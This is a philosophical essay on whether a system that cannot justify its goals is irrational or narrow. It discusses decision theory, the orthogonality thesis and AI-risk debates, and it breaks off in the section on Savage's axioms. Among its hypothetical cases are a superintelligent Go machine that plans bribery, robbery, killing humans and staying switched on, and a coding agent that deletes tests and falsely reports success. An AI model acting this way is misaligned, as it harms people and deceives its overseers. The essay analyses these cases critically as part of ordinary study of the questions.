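# Is a system that cannot justify its goals irrational or merely narrow?

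## What counts as irrational and what counts as narrow

An agent can be very good at reaching a goal without being able to say why the goal is worth reaching. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe a woman called Talia who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. The counting brings her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could spend better. Suppose, going a little beyond their description, that she is excellent at it but cannot say why the number matters. She pegs the lawn into squares with string, keeps a tally for each, recounts a few to estimate her error, and finishes early.

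Talia may be irrational, or she may reason perfectly well but leave a question out, in which case her fault, if she has one, is narrowness. Versions of this dispute appear in several fields. Kantians in moral philosophy hold that wrongdoing involves irrationality, and followers of Hume deny it. Economists build models of rational choice that take people's goals as given. The dispute also bears on machine intelligence, where Nick Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Much of the disagreement arises because "irrational", "narrow" and "justify" each have more than one meaning.

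### Goals, utilities and a small calculation

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Talia can justify buying string because the string marks the squares, the squares prevent double counting, and avoiding double counting makes the total correct. Her justification ends there because the total is her final goal, and the earlier steps matter only because they lead to it.

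Decision theory is the formal study of how beliefs and preferences should fit together in choice. It represents goals with a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jill, who lists her alternatives on lined paper with the ones she prefers in higher rows. Any numbering that assigns higher numbers to higher rows can serve as her utility function. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, usefulness, or a further good that anyone seeks.

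Ranking the outcomes is enough when an agent knows which outcome each option will bring. Under uncertainty, the agent also needs to know how strongly it prefers one outcome to another, which can be measured using lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. This weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility, and on the orthodox theory an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility.

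Suppose that, on the same scale, an exact count is worth 1 to Talia, a good estimate 0.75, and no count 0. If she counts every blade, she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing before the mower comes and otherwise ends up with nothing, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If she counts a few sample squares and multiplies, she is certain to get the estimate, which is worth 0.75, so she should sample. If her chance of finishing were 90 per cent, she should count every blade.

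This arithmetic doesn't show whether a count of grass is worth having. The 1 only marks the top of Talia's scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people could assign the same utilities to the same holidays even if one sees them as ranging from living hell to a dream come true and the other sees them as ranging from bad to quite bad. The encyclopedia therefore presents decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The economists' model is just as permissive about single preferences. Under that model, Peter's preference for a side serving of mouse droppings over carrots becomes a problem only when he adds that he would rather be healthy than unhealthy.

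### Four standards

Someone who wants to assess Talia has at least four standards available.

An agent's instrumental success is how well her chosen means serve her goal. Any assessment of it has to exclude luck, because good choices can rest on false beliefs. Parfit (2001) gives the case of a man who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to.

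Coherence is consistency among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink, 2023) lists the usual failures, including contradictory beliefs, failing to intend what you judge you ought to do, and preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Decision theorists state part of this standard as axioms.

A goal is stable under reflection if the agent would keep it after thinking it through with the facts and criticisms in view. The best-known version of this test is reflective equilibrium, the state in which general principles and particular judgements have been adjusted to each other until they fit. Talia might well pass, since she could reflect for a week and still want the number.

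The remaining standard is response to reasons, where a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief, an act or a goal. If there is no reason to count grass and good reason to do something else, Talia falls short of this standard, however well she meets the other three.

### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers now call coherence among attitudes structural rationality, and responding correctly to reasons substantive rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates a failure of structural rationality with someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes, but she fails substantively because there are strong reasons against the bet.

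Fogal and Worsnip's Talia has both a substantive and a structural fault. The substantive fault is that she wants to count blades of grass, which she has no good reason to do. The structural fault is that she does not intend the means to her own end, since she knows she must keep track of the blades she has counted but cannot be bothered to. This second fault is not a failure to respond to reasons, because a pointless count gives her no good reason to keep track. The efficient Talia who pegs out her lawn has only the substantive fault.

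Repairs of this kind can even make an agent worse. Fogal and Worsnip compare two brothers who each believe that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he cannot fly, so his beliefs are inconsistent. Tim concludes that he can. Tim is more coherent, but he has two beliefs that go against his evidence, while Tom has one.

The charges of irrationality and narrowness also need different premises. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop. They can still agree that the pair is irrational. But the charge that the efficient Talia is narrow needs a premise about what is worth doing, and she can reject that premise without contradicting herself.

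John Broome would reserve the word "rational" for coherence. He argues that a person's rationality depends only on her state of mind, whereas her reasons depend on the facts. In his example, Lois has fish in front of her that contains salmonella. This is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know about the salmonella and is not irrational if she eats the fish. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it only requires agents to respond to the reasons their evidence makes available. Fogal and Worsnip imagine a man in a mechanic's garage who drinks a glass of what looks and smells like petrol because he believes it is gin and tonic. His intention matches his beliefs, but in an ordinary sense of the word he is irrational to drink it. They also point out that Broome himself describes a belief as rational because good evidence supports it, which is the usage he wants to abolish.

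These replies are strongest for beliefs, and for acts that rest on beliefs. The coherence-only view has far fewer adherents in the theory of knowledge than in the theory of action, because the flat-earther has evidence and ignores it. If Talia ignores anything, it is that counting grass is not worth doing, and it is much less clear what evidence of that would look like. Fogal and Worsnip find it natural to call her irrational, unless she has met highly misleading evidence that the pastime is worthwhile, so they evidently think there can be evidence about what is worth doing. A reader who doubts this can accept everything said about the petrol case without concluding that Talia is irrational.

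Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Fitting Things Together* reports that some philosophers now take the opposite extreme from Broome, holding that rationality is fundamentally response to reasons and that coherence matters only as a by-product. For them, Talia is irrational without qualification. Critics object that attitudes can be irrational in combination even when a person's reasons permit each one. For example, a woman may be free to go to the supermarket or not, and so free to cycle or not. But it is still irrational for her to intend to go, believe she must cycle to get there, and not intend to cycle.

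Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* shows how the double meaning of "irrational" can make an argument fail. Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that a man who sees no reason to obey morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She inferred that moral requirements do not give everyone reasons to act. In Worsnip's reconstruction, Foot assumes that if morality did give everyone reasons, breaking its rules would be irrational, and then observes that breaking them need not be irrational. The assumption is plausible only for substantive irrationality, and the observation is obvious only for structural irrationality, so the conclusion does not follow. It is just as tempting to make the converse mistake about Talia and conclude from her lack of a good reason to count that something must have gone wrong in her reasoning.

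### Scanlon's restricted use of "irrational"

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to distinguish irrationality from narrowness. For Scanlon, a person is irrational in the clearest sense when her attitudes conflict with her own judgements. The book chapter *Predictably Irrational?*, which defends his account, uses the example of someone who fears the spider in the bath while judging that there is nothing to fear. Mistakes and careless inferences leave a person "open to rational criticism" without making her irrational. Someone who misses a sound reason altogether still has a rational failing on this view, which Macleod (2001), in *Making Moral Judgements and Giving Reasons*, suggests calling "unreasonable or insensitive".

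Parfit objected that this use of "irrational" is too narrow. He argued that the word ordinarily expresses the same strong criticism as "foolish", "stupid" and "crazy", and applies to people who fail to respond to clear and decisive reasons, whether or not they recognise them. *Predictably Irrational?* replies partly by listing the difference between being irrational and being open to rational criticism among its platitudes, but this would not persuade Parfit, who denies that difference. A better argument in the same chapter is that the broad usage groups together different kinds of failing. For example, Oliver believes that explosives brought down the twin towers. His conclusion follows from his premises, and he has a reason for dismissing official denials. His mistake is to give conspiracy theorists too much weight and a technical investigation too little, and merely calling him irrational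 does not identify that mistake.

In Scanlon's usage, the efficient Talia is not irrational, because she has never judged that the count is pointless. She would be irrational if she came to judge that the reasons against counting were decisive and kept counting anyway.

### Two ways to be narrow

"Narrow" can describe an agent's competence. A prodigy who can multiply ten-digit numbers but cannot plan a meal is narrow in this sense, and the remedy is more skills. It can also describe what an agent counts as relevant. A more capable Talia could master botany, surveying, contract law and the psychology of her neighbours, and use all of it to protect her lawn until the count is done. She could predict exactly how the neighbours will complain about the floodlights, but she would treat their complaints as obstacles and give their lost sleep no weight when she chooses her goals.

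More skill does not cure this second narrowness, but it is not always a fault. A judge who disregards the defendant's wealth is narrow in the same way and is right to be. Disregarding a consideration is a fault only when the consideration is a reason that bears on the case. A system that is "merely narrow" may therefore still be at fault. If the neighbours' sleep is a reason to turn off the lights, and Talia has every indication that it is, her narrowness is a failure of substantive rationality. Parfit could call it irrational, and Scanlon would use a word like "insensitive" for the same fault.

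### Three ways of being unable to justify a goal

An agent may lack the concept of justification and pursue its goal without any idea that goals can be better or worse supported. Such an agent could still be fairly sophisticated. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen takes rational reflection to involve judgements about what is good or what one ought to do. But forming desires about one's own desires does not, in principle, require such judgements. An agent could want to keep wanting what it wants without ever having asked whether it should.

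Talia's predicament is more familiar, because she understands the demand for a justification but has no argument that meets it. That alone cannot make her irrational, or nearly everyone would be, because justifying one goal by another stops at whatever a person wants for its own sake. Someone who wants to avoid agony may also have no further justification. The difference, if there is one, is that agony is a reason to avoid something even if nobody can supply an argument, while a tally of grass is not much of a reason for anything. Talia would then lack a good reason as well as an argument, which is a separate defect.

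The agent may instead argue in a circle, saying that the count matters because finishing it would bring the total closer to completion. Broome points out that every proposition entails itself, so if following from an agent's beliefs were enough to make a belief reasonable, any belief could make itself reasonable. A circular defence of a goal is likewise coherent and easy to produce, and the defender of any rival goal can produce one too.

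### The arational

Besides irrational or narrow, a system can be arational, meaning that the terms rational and irrational don't apply to it. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees is an example. As *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* puts it, "Chemists offer no advice to benzine molecules". An observer can easily fit a utility function to the thermostat, with the highest utility at 20 degrees and lower utility on either side, so a system isn't open to rational criticism merely because a utility function describes its behaviour.

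Scanlon sets a stricter condition. A rational creature must be able to recognise, assess and be moved by reasons. He calls its beliefs, fears and intentions "judgement-sensitive", meaning that an ideally rational person would acquire them on judging that there were sufficient reasons for them and lose them on judging that there were not. People who act against their own judgement still have this capacity, which is why we can fairly call their actions irrational.

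Some systems might meet this condition only in part. Suppose a system revises its beliefs when the evidence changes and drops a plan when it finds a better one, but has a final goal that no judgement could shift. Its beliefs and plans are open to criticism. It is harder to say whether the goal is, and two human states suggest different answers. Hunger can persist after a large meal, whatever the person thinks about it, and nobody calls it irrational. Fear of a spider in the bath can persist too, but it counts as irrational because fear is a kind of attitude that generally responds to judgement. The system's goal is more like the fear if its final goals ever respond to its assessment of reasons, and more like the hunger if it makes no such assessments of final goals.

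## A Go-playing machine that never asks whether winning matters

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays it better than people do, but does not evaluate whether winning matters. This is unsurprising, because AlphaGo can evaluate only positions on a board. A harder case is a machine that has the same goal but understands the rest of the world at least as well as people do. It is unclear whether such a machine could go on caring only about Go, and what that would show about its intelligence if it did.

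### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where each point stands for a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that agents "can freely vary" along both axes. On this view, a machine could be extremely intelligent and have as its only final goal to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

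The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false" and defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is simple enough for the agent to use and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

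Both versions are about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine the goal its designers want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a trained system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

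Armstrong supports the thesis by spelling out what someone who denies it would have to believe. If no highly intelligent agent could have winning at Go as its final goal, then no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are plainly false for machines whose utility function is a separate part, because programmers can replace that function without changing the planning machinery. He notes that many designs, including neural networks, have no such separate part, so he needs further arguments for them.

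### Why Bostrom speaks of intelligence and not rationality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept. Parfit, for instance, thought some preferences, such as a hedonist's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, were irrational in themselves. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says that even if Parfit is right, the hedonist could plan impeccably and therefore be highly intelligent.

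Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and act on, an agent might lack the faculty for grasping them and still have every faculty that planning requires. It would not be fully rational, but it could still greatly influence the world, and Bostrom wants to predict what such systems would do.

The orthogonality thesis therefore does not settle whether an agent with a pointless goal is irrational. A Kantian could accept the thesis and still call an agent whose only goal is to count grains of sand deeply irrational. But if planning well in the open world required an ability to assess goals, the agent Bostrom describes could not exist.

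### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise this difficulty in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* through an argument they attribute to Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. One premise, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could lead to human extinction. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true under the right interpretation but deny that the conclusion follows.

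They argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence of the kind humans have, but greater. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that shifts the meaning of a key term like this equivocates, and is invalid even if its premises are true. Worsnip found the same fault in Foot's argument about villainy and irrationality.

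One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a superintelligent mind. The rest of that mind might be able to assess goals.

To repair the argument, its defenders have to use one notion of intelligence throughout. If they choose general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it mattered, and a far greater intellect could presumably do the same.

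If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. A chess program can be superb at finding moves without any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take into account more than the position, including such things as its power supply and its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving between narrower and wider "frames", where a frame determines what is relevant to a problem. They regard this ability as an important feature of general intelligence.

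### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem of fighting and staying alive remains much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and may even decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that endangered humanity would have to resemble the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant in this way would stop before seeing the relevance of reflecting on its goals. They think any line drawn there looks arbitrary.

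The example of the general supports less than they need. She gives up the battle for the sake of the war, but she does not ask whether the war is worth fighting, and she could be a brilliant commander without ever asking. The same is true of their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. Before she sat down, she presumably already cared more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. In both cases, someone drops a lesser goal for a greater one she already has.

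So the line they find arbitrary may just be the line between means and ends. A machine that wants only to win at Go has a reason to think about power stations, because it needs electricity to win, and about its opponent's debts, because they might make her open to a bribe. Nothing in this sequence gives it a similar reason to ask whether winning matters. It might ask anyway, as people do, but its skill at taking more into account does not show that it would.

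### AlphaGo+++

Müller and Cannon also imagine a massively improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, and list some thoughts that would be accessible to it on the standard picture and some that would not. The accessible thoughts include "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", a plan to rob a bank and bribe the opponent, and the idea of killing all humans to improve its chances. The inaccessible ones include "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, everything else being equal" and "Some goals are better than others". It seems strange that a machine could plan a bank robbery but not form the thought that some goals are better than others.

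Bostrom probably does not have to say this. Several of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts are partly predictions that the machine would need. One is that world domination would involve suppressing people, who may suffer. A machine that planned to dominate the world would have to know this, because people who suffer tend to resist. Another is that stabbing a human hurts and should therefore be avoided. The machine could hardly understand people without knowing that stabbing hurts, so only the advice to avoid it is in dispute. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent could have and does not limit what the agent could think about goals.

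### Four explanations of why it might keep its goal

Müller and Cannon consider four explanations of why a superintelligent agent might keep a goal like this. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

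Häggström (2021), a mathematician who writes on AI risk, goes through the same list in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it outdoes humans in all the domains that matter, including ethical reasoning.

Häggström leaves open whether the machine would use this ability. It would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent, but less clearly on its final goal. He calls it a wild extrapolation to infer that a more intelligent being would reflect on its life more than people do just because people do so more than other animals. He thinks the answer may depend on how designers build the machine.

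He defends the explanation that it would reflect on its goal but not revise it, at least in ordinary circumstances, because an agent that judges a new goal by its present one will usually prefer the present one. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that might promise a paperclip maximiser a mountain of paperclips for changing its goal and threaten to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximiser refused.

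Häggström rejects the idea that the machine would revise its goal and then fail to act on the new one. In AI research, a system's goal is whatever its actions aim to achieve, so a goal it never acted on would not be its goal.

Human beings show that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals, but this does not refute the orthogonality thesis. A refutation would have to show that sufficient intelligence makes an agent revise its bad goals, and the human record on this is mixed. Armstrong points out that eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian to the vindictive, and that a few did real evil.

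### Considering a thought and concluding that it is true

Häggström's most useful point is that "accessible" is ambiguous. A proposition is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. In his example, anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligent agents are less likely to conclude that it is. So failing to reach a conclusion counts against an agent's intelligence only if the conclusion is true.

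A superintelligent Go machine could consider everything that Müller and Cannon say it cannot. Which propositions it would accept depends on which are true, and that depends on what their words mean. One of Müller and Cannon's propositions is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström argues that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, the number of wins is the same whether the humans live or die, so killing them has zero utility. On this account, the proposition is false, and the machine would reject it because it is intelligent enough to recognize that.

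This distinction refutes the idea that the machine is incapable of certain thoughts. Translating "negative utility" as "fewer wins" is more questionable, and the sentence "Some goals are better than others" shows why. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the sentence is true, and the machine can easily conclude it, since an agent that aims to win will win more games than one that aims to count sand. But someone who asks whether winning matters will not accept this as an answer, because she wants to know whether wins are a sensible measure of goals.

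A superintelligent machine would have to understand her question to predict what people say when they argue about it. So the comparison with green cheese works as a defence of the machine only if "some goals are better than others" is not true in her sense. If it is true, a machine that fails to recognise it has missed a truth. Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on, though he is sceptical that there are.

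### Whether rigidity is a kind of clarity

Häggström also has a less flattering explanation of human flexibility. People lack clear insight into their own final goals, if they have any, and some of them try one goal after another until something suits them. Because the machine has a clear goal, he reads its rigid pursuit of that goal as "steadfastness and resolution" rather than an inability to think outside the box. He says one of the closest human approximations is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin.

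This is partly right, since changing one's goals does not prove intelligence. A person who drops chess for stamp collecting, and then stamp collecting for sailing, because she gets bored has not shown any special insight into what is worth doing. An agent could also keep a goal after thinking very hard about it.

Rigidity is still poor evidence of clarity. A thermostat is at least as rigid as the Go machine, and it has no insight into anything. The addict is also an awkward example, because many addicts judge that they ought to stop. By Scanlon's test, an addict who judges this and robs his mother anyway is irrational, so it would be odd to praise his resolution. An agent can also be clear about what it wants without knowing whether that is worth wanting, as Talia is when she counts the grass.

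The claim is also somewhat protected from counterexamples. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that protecting ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but to maximise them until something worthier turned up. On this answer, an agent that switched to a worthier goal would never count as revising its final goal, because the switch would show that it had had a different final goal all along. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", since he assumes that stable final goals are possible. The imagined machine keeps its goal because the people who invented it describe it that way, and their description does not show that the machine sees its situation clearly.

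### Müller's replies

Müller answered related objections in an online discussion of the paper, where he posted as VCM. One reader was unsure what was meant by an item on the list of inaccessible thoughts, that maximal overall utility is better than minimal overall utility. Müller explained that he meant pleasure and pain in Jeremy Bentham's sense. He wrote that nobody had to agree with the proposition, only that it was "worth considering", and he interprets the orthogonality thesis as ruling that out. In Häggström's terms, this is a complaint about weak accessibility, and it fails because the thesis does not rule out considering the proposition.

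Another question was whether a machine's reflection on its goals would resemble human reflection on morality. VCM answered that one might say he and Cannon assume the results "are not random". This is a weak assumption, because the results could depend systematically on the machine's original goal and have nothing to do with human morality.

Müller also granted that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that perhaps some goal would have to stay fixed for an agent "to judge anything at all". This weakens his case considerably. A woman who gives up counting sand because it keeps her from her friends relies on the value of friendship without questioning it at the time, just as the Go machine relies on the value of winning. Since both judge by something fixed, Müller would have to argue that winning is a worse standard than friendship to fault the machine. That would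 be a claim about what there is reason to care about, which he could not derive from the definition of intelligence.

VCM had a stronger point when he complained that instrumental intelligence is under-defined. People tend to imagine themselves inside the machine and ask what they would do if they had its utility function. He thought they should explain in more detail what instrumental intelligence would be in the machines engineers are actually creating. The best known of those machines are now large language models, which gain their abilities by learning to predict human writing. Some recent authors think these models count against the orthogonality thesis.

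### Recent arguments that intelligence brings values with it

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to test and improve robots' behaviour, presents its data as an apparent challenge to the thesis. It concludes that systems naturally acquire common sense as they move from narrow skills such as chess or Go towards general intelligence, and that this makes a paperclip catastrophe unlikely. But common sense is largely knowledge of how the world works and of what people expect and object to. AlphaGo+++ would have plenty of this knowledge and would use it to plan the bribe. If today's systems also behave well, their training may explain this as easily as their intelligence does.

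*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without examining everything. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^2000 possible sequences. No computer could work out the utility of each. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly all the possibilities, and Heylighen argues that values determine which ones it ignores. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has learned anything about poison. He calls values "relevance filters" and holds that in living things they evolved together with knowledge.

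According to Heylighen, language models pick up such filters from their training texts. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it looks for plausible next steps, which do not include feeding people into the machinery. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He adds that if a developer forced a machine to follow only a single utility function, the frame problem would return. The machine would have to list every possible obstacle to paperclip production, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and compare all the ways of dealing with them.

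This shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but not that it needs moral values to do so. Chess is an inconvenient example for Heylighen, because programs play it superbly although none can examine 10^88 sequences. They search selectively, using estimates of which positions are promising, and all of those estimates serve the goal of winning. Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", which covers preferring a strong board position as well as preferring kindness, so intelligence may well need preferences of some kind without needing moral ones.

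He could reply that chess is a closed world and that a single-minded system would never work outside one. That may be true of some designs. But his main reason for thinking so is that nobody can search all the possibilities, and a single-minded system would not have to. It could learn from human texts what usually matters in a situation and use this to pursue its own goal. Swindlers already do something similar when they use their ordinary human sense of what is relevant in a conversation to find out where a victim keeps her savings.

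Heylighen's other claims about language models strengthen the objection. He says they have no inherent values and take their goals from their users, some of whom may be terrorists or criminals. Developers must therefore train the models to refuse certain requests, and he admits that users may find ways around this. If knowing how to build a bomb always came with a reluctance to help bombers, this training would be unnecessary. The need for it suggests that the same abilities can serve very different goals, which is close to what Bostrom claimed.

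The remaining argument is about evidence. Bostrom's graph includes every possible agent, while language models come from a small part of it where systems learn from human writing. Someone who knows that a system came from that part may be able to guess a good deal about its values. Armstrong's restricted thesis allows for this, since it concerns what we can infer about an agent's goals from high intelligence alone. Language models also fit badly with Häggström's picture of a machine with perfect insight into its one goal. As Heylighen observes, their answers to different prompts may seem to imply different and even inconsistent values, so it is unclear what single goal they could have insight into.

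### Intelligence and wisdom

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, takes the opposite side from Heylighen. He uses "intelligence" to mean optimising for a given goal, and "wisdom" to mean asking whether anyone should optimise for that goal at all. In one of his examples, a coding agent is told to clean up a software project's files. It deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang proposes that designers add a separate layer to such systems to check a plan's time horizon, whom the plan affects and what it would make irreversible.

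Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would attend to these things anyway, because they affect its chances of reaching any goal. One of his answers is that intelligence does not imply wisdom, because if it did, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and he holds that it is true. This begs the question, since a person who makes the objection probably rejects the thesis too. His better answer is that language models have become dramatically more capable in three years but still flatter their users and raise concerns about unsafe use of tools. Even so, an agent that deletes the tests may have misunderstood what "clean up" meant, which would be a failure of intelligence. Chang admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

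The objection is also weak because an agent that considers other people for their effect on its chances of success sees them only as helps or hindrances. AlphaGo+++ already does this when it works out whom to bribe, and Talia does it with her neighbours.

### The sense in which the machine is narrow

The existing AlphaGo is narrow in its competence because it can only play Go. AlphaGo+++ isn't limited to Go, but it is narrow in what it counts as relevant when it decides what to pursue. It could forecast in detail how much its victims would suffer, but their suffering would affect its plans only if it changed the odds of winning.

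Greater intelligence in Bostrom's sense would improve the machine's forecast but would not make it give the suffering any weight. Müller and Cannon expect that a competent enough machine would lose this second kind of narrowness as well. That may be so, but their arguments do not show that it must. However well the machine plays, its narrowness is a failure of substantive rationality if the suffering gives it an evident reason to stop, as with Talia and her neighbours' sleep.

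## Savage and Allais: correcting one's own preferences

The complaint against AlphaGo+++ was that it cares about the wrong things. An agent can also be incoherent, whatever it cares about. The American statistician Leonard Savage wrote the best-known list of coherence axioms, then violated one of them over lunch in 1952. He later examined his preferences, found the conflict, concluded that he had made a mistake and changed one of the preferences. Many systems cannot do that, and it isn't clear whether this makes them less rational than Savage or just means that the charge of irrationality doesn't apply to them.

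### The axioms of coherence

Write A ≽ B when an agent likes A at least as much as B. Transitivity requires that

if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A traveller who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

Independence is about lotteries. Let pA + (1 − p)C stand for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence requires that

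if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, whatever C and p are.

Suppose someone offers the traveller a coin toss in which tails means staying at home. She should like the toss with Cardiff on heads at least as much as the toss with Bangkok on heads, because tails leaves her at home either way.

Savage wanted a version of this idea for choices in which nobody supplies the probabilities. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, retell his example of a businessman who is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and used it to support a formal axiom, P2, which often goes by the same name. The axiom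 concerns four acts, whose outcomes depend on whether some event E happens:

| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

P2 requires that f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′. The acts in each pair differ only if E happens, in which case one yields X and the other Y. The outcome they share otherwise, Z or W, should not affect the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the acts must not change the probability of E. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit cannot apply P2 to the event that he reaches eighty, because quitting makes that event more likely.

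Savage's list also includes completeness, which requires an agent to have some ranking of any two options.

### A money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and would pay $10 each time to swap her ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Amsterdam and $100. A dealer charges her $10 to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, another $10 to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and another $10 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She now has her original ticket and $70, and after two more rounds she has the same ticket and $10.

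The dealer doesn't need an opinion about which city is nicest. Each swap gave the traveller a ticket she preferred, even after the fee, but together the swaps left her with the same ticket she started with and less money, which she herself ranks as worse. The same trick would work on a machine that cared only about paperclips, as long as the dealer charged it in paperclips.

People disagree about how much this proves. A traveller who sees the third swap coming might refuse the first. Sugden and Robin Cubitt have argued that money-pump arguments are generally invalid, and Dietrich and colleagues think Savage was wise not to rely on them. Transitivity itself also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares each pair of cars by the quality that stands out, which is speed for one pair, safety for another and beauty for a third. Some philosophers see no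 reason why her three judgements should form a consistent ranking. Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, so anyone whose preferences are judgements about what is better has to rank the cars consistently.

### What the representation theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the greater expected utility. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

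Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among acts, without assuming that probabilities are given. He shows that anyone who satisfies his six axioms behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, using a utility function and a single set of probabilities.

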